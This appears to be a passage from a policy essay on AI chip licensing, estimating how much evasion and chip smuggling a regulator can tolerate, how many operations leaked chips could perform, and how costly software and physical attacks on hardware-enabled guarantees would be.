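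Access is most likely to persuade buyers in countries such as Malaysia, who need approval for the best chips and whose governments have less reason to block the purchase. It offers nothing to American buyers, who can already get the same chips without a license. A government that wanted to license their chips would have to make licensing compulsory or offer another incentive. For example, it could promise to refund a chip's remaining value if it refused a renewal without finding that the owner had broken the rules. The owner would still lose computing time but would no longer risk the full purchase price.

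## How much evasion a license scheme can tolerate

Some owners will try to run their chips without a license, however attractive the terms. A vendor can tolerate this evasion because it loses at most one sale per unlicensed user. A regulator's loss depends on who holds the unlicensed chips and whether they can combine them. Some AI chip governance goals can tolerate a little evasion. An effort to slow a rival country's AI industry would still work if a few percent of chips ran unlicensed, but an effort to prevent all misuse of an existing AI model would not.

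### Why vendors stop short of full enforcement

A vendor can reduce leakage by improving its locks, auditing customers or suing them. Suppose it spends e dollars on this. It gains R(e) from people who start paying and loses A(e) in sales to honest customers who resent the inconvenience. Its overall gain is

R(e) − A(e) − e.

It should stop when the next dollar of enforcement brings in only a dollar, after subtracting the sales it loses:

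R′(e) − A′(e) = 1.

Suppose 10,000 people use a program without paying, and a fifth of them would buy it for $100 if the vendor blocked them. Each $20,000 the vendor spends on enforcement blocks half of the remaining unlicensed users, but it also annoys paying customers, who together spend $10,000 less.

| Total spent on enforcement | Unlicensed users left | Revenue from the latest $20,000 | Sales lost | Gain after costs |
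|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20,000 | 5,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| $40,000 | 2,500 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | 1,250 | $25,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| $80,000 | 625 | $12,500 | $10,000 | −$17,500 |

The vendor should stop spending at $40,000, with 2,500 people still using the program for free. Most of them cost the vendor nothing, because four out of five would never have bought it.

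Conner and Rumelt (1991) and Takeyama (1994) argued that unlicensed users can even help a vendor by raising its product's value. Suppose 5,000 unlicensed users make a program worth $5 more to each of 10,000 paying customers, because more people can open the same files. The vendor can then charge those customers $50,000 more in total. If it blocked the unlicensed users, it would break even only if roughly one in ten of them then bought the program for $100.

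An audit lets a vendor recover money after unlicensed use. If audits catch a fraction q of that use and the vendor charges m times the normal price for it, evasion costs more on average than buying a license when q × m is greater than 1. A vendor that catches a quarter of unlicensed use would have to charge more than four times the normal price. Cisco asks customers who exceed their licenses to buy the ones they lack, which works only if most of them are honest. A regulator could fine an AI company that has assets to seize, but it would struggle to collect from a smuggler abroad.

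Vendors can tolerate a good deal of evasion. Microsoft still sells Windows despite imitation activation hosts, and Nvidia still sells its virtual GPU software despite unofficial license servers. A chip maker has even less reason to pursue evaders, because a pirated program may represent a lost sale, but the chip maker has already been paid for almost every smuggled chip.

### What 2% of a million chips could train

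Suppose a regulator licenses one million AI chips and 2% of them run without a valid license. If each of these 20,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and runs for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), together they perform

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The unlicensed chips could therefore train a model using six times that many operations.

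For comparison, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 and 6.4 × 10^25 to train GPT-4.5. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, from the discussion site LessWrong, implies almost five times as much.

The leading models of 2026 probably took far more computation. The same LessWrong source suggests 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, reaches this figure by assuming that 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilization. The 20,000 unlicensed chips would do about 5% of that work in 90 days and need about five years to finish it. The 200,000-chip estimate assumes less precise arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast as the chips in this example. At that speed, the unlicensed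 chips would do about 10% of the work in 90 days.

The calculation can also run backwards. If a regulator wants to prevent a training run of T operations, the largest share of chips it can allow to leak is

T / (N × r × u × t),

where N is the number of licensed chips, r is each chip's speed, u is its utilization and t is the length of the training run in seconds. This assumes that a single group controls all the leaked chips.

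| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of one million chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 10^26 operations (US reporting threshold, revoked in 2025) | 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.3 × 10^27 operations (leading 2026 models) | 418,000 | 42% |

A patient owner needs fewer chips. About 800 of them could pass the EU threshold in a year.

The right limit will also change. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, 20,000 chips that could supply 5% of the computing for a leading training run would supply only 1% a year later. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The holders of leaked chips could therefore fall further behind the leading companies while still training models that are more dangerous each year.

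### How many chips smugglers move

No AI chip needs an operating license today, so nobody can measure how often owners would evade one. Smuggling figures at least show how many chips people will obtain illegally.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

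Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled. The first began with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers lowered this figure to account for possibly false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

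Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000. Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million.

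Smuggling has apparently continued since. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's total, the total is about 22 million. A leak of 2% would then be 440,000, enough to match the estimated training compute of a leading 2026 model in about 90 days. A regulator should set its limit on evasion as an amount of computing power, because the same percentage represents more chips as the total grows.

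### Scattered chips and pooled chips

Together, the smuggled chips could train a model as large as any of 2026's leading ones, but they do not all belong to one buyer. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At the speed assumed above, 300 chips would reach less than a tenth of the EU's threshold in 90 days. Another seller described an order for 2,000 chips, which would take almost five months to reach it.

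Two much larger operations account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One is the Super Micro case, which allegedly involved servers with the computing power of about 141,000 H100s. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose data centers reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. A single buyer with all the servers in the Super Micro case could perform more than 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, close to the estimate for training xAI's Grok 4. But the allegations are unproven, and the servers allegedly passed through several brokers, who may have sold them to many buyers.

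A regulator that could not stop every leak could therefore still try to keep leaked chips from being gathered in one place. Large purchases are easier to notice, but noticing one may not be enough to stop it. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order among the successful diversions.

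Chips also no longer have to be in one building to work together. Ansari cites research showing that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. In one such project, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest training runs. Scattered chip owners would also need a reason to cooperate, which a government that wanted a large model could provide.

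### A perfect lock or an expensive attack

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) have the strictest security requirement. In this design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules, which could include an operating license. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) calls for "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device, even through sophisticated physical tampering.

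The memo's first reason is that penalties may come too late if a violation causes a catastrophe. The second is that rival countries need to be confident that none of them can break the rules, because otherwise each will worry that another could release more powerful AI first.

Petrie helped to develop FlexHEG but set a lower standard for his 2024 firmware design. Petrie wrote that it is most important to stop attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. If an attack costs F to develop and c to carry out on each chip, the cost per chip for an attacker with n chips is

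F / n + c.

Suppose a software attack costs $20 million to develop and $10 per chip to use. For 20,000 chips, that averages $1,010 per chip. A physical attack might cost only $1 million to develop, but $50,000 per chip for expert laboratory work. For the same 20,000 chips, that averages $50,050 per chip, or about $1 billion in total. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer might pay up to $30,000 extra for a $30,000 chip, which would make only the software attack worthwhile.

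In the interim report on FlexHEG, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, published the same month as the memo, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) accept a similar standard as a fallback. They describe a design that nobody could bypass as the ideal, and one that costs too much to bypass on each device as a "somewhat easier goal". They also note that putting several chips in one enclosure would let an attacker reach all of them by defeating that enclosure.

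By 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had largely given up on a perfect lock for early versions of the device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they consider it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust the device to be flawless before it had seen wide use, and they expect determined groups will always find some chips without it. They therefore recommend adding inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work.

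This change also reduces privacy. If the lock can fail, inspectors have to visit, and they need to know who owns each chip and where it is. According to the memo, FlexHEG was supposed to remove the need for inspections and a central register of chips.

Ansari proposes a standard between these positions. Evasion should cost companies and well-funded private groups more than compliance. A government with advanced laboratories might defeat individual chips, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Comparing evasion with compliance makes sense when an owner is trying to avoid a fee or paperwork. If a regulator has refused the owner a license, evasion has to cost more than the chip's work is worth, or more than getting the same computing power elsewhere.

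### Leaks that arrive all at once

Actual leakage could be much more uneven than the steady 2% assumed for ease of calculation. Physical attacks would release chips one at a time, while a flaw in the license check could release most of them at once. If there were a 1% chance each year that such a flaw released all of a million chips, the average would be 10,000 unlicensed chips a year, but the actual number would be zero in most years and a million in a bad one.

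The chip maker could cause such a failure by mistake. Petrie warns that if the maker released one flawed firmware version, owners could keep using it indefinitely on any chip they had not updated since. Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release and an update that blocks the old version, but an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would not install the update.

A stolen signing key would be just as serious. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief would need more than one key. According to Ansari, the most serious threat from governments is a secret change made during design or manufacturing, because one change could affect every chip in a production run.

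### Restricting one kind of work

In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards while leaving them usable for other work. Petrie expected a basic license check to be easier to build than this restriction, because it would stop all work without having to distinguish one kind from another.

If a regulator let chips run AI models but not train them, prohibited training could get through because the system misidentified it, as well as because users broke the locks. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those tests covered ten types of model in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work. If 5% of prohibited training passed as something else, that alone would exceed the 2% leak in the example. If the system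 also mistook 5% of permitted work for training, it could interrupt 50,000 out of a million compliant chips.

Like IBM's mainframes, an AI chip could not check its user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system searching for weaknesses in a computer network. The calculations could be identical whether the user planned to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

### Goals that survive some leakage

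A license scheme would still deter theft if thieves could unlock a small share of stolen chips. A thief who could unlock only 2% of them would have little reason to steal any, unless the rest were valuable as spare parts.

Export controls can still slow a rival country's AI industry when some chips are smuggled in, though by less. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, smuggling has increased China's computing power by about half. This has weakened the export controls, but China still has less computing power than it could have bought without them.

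For the same reason, a regulator should compare an imperfect license scheme with the policy it would replace. Suppose a government allowed a million licensed chips into a country that it now bars from buying them, and 20,000 ended up in unauthorized hands. If licensing also ended a larger smuggling trade, fewer chips would be in unauthorized hands than before. But a flaw that unlocked all the chips at once would leave the government worse off than under the ban. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in such controls before relaxing export restrictions.

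An international agreement to limit AI development could also survive some cheating, provided that other countries detected it quickly. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues (2025) find that an agreement would be stable if three conditions held. A country that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, uncoordinated development would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning would be at most 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. These figures roughly balance. If losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth

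0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

compared with 1 for keeping it. A few thousand hidden chips would threaten such an agreement only if they gave their owner a large lead before anyone noticed.

### Goals that do not

Much less leakage would be enough to defeat a license scheme meant to prevent the misuse of existing models. Ansari cites research finding that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 1% is 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which 20,000 unlicensed chips could perform in under three weeks. The chips' operators would need a copy of the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Running a model for a single user takes far fewer chips.

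A license would also fail if its purpose were to prevent every training run above the EU's threshold. A single group with 3,200 unlicensed chips could exceed it in 90 days, and both of the largest alleged smuggling operations moved many times that number.

If one such run could cause a catastrophe, the FlexHEG memo would be right that no bypass is acceptable. But even a perfect lock would not rule out such a run while enough chips without the lock remained in use to carry it out.
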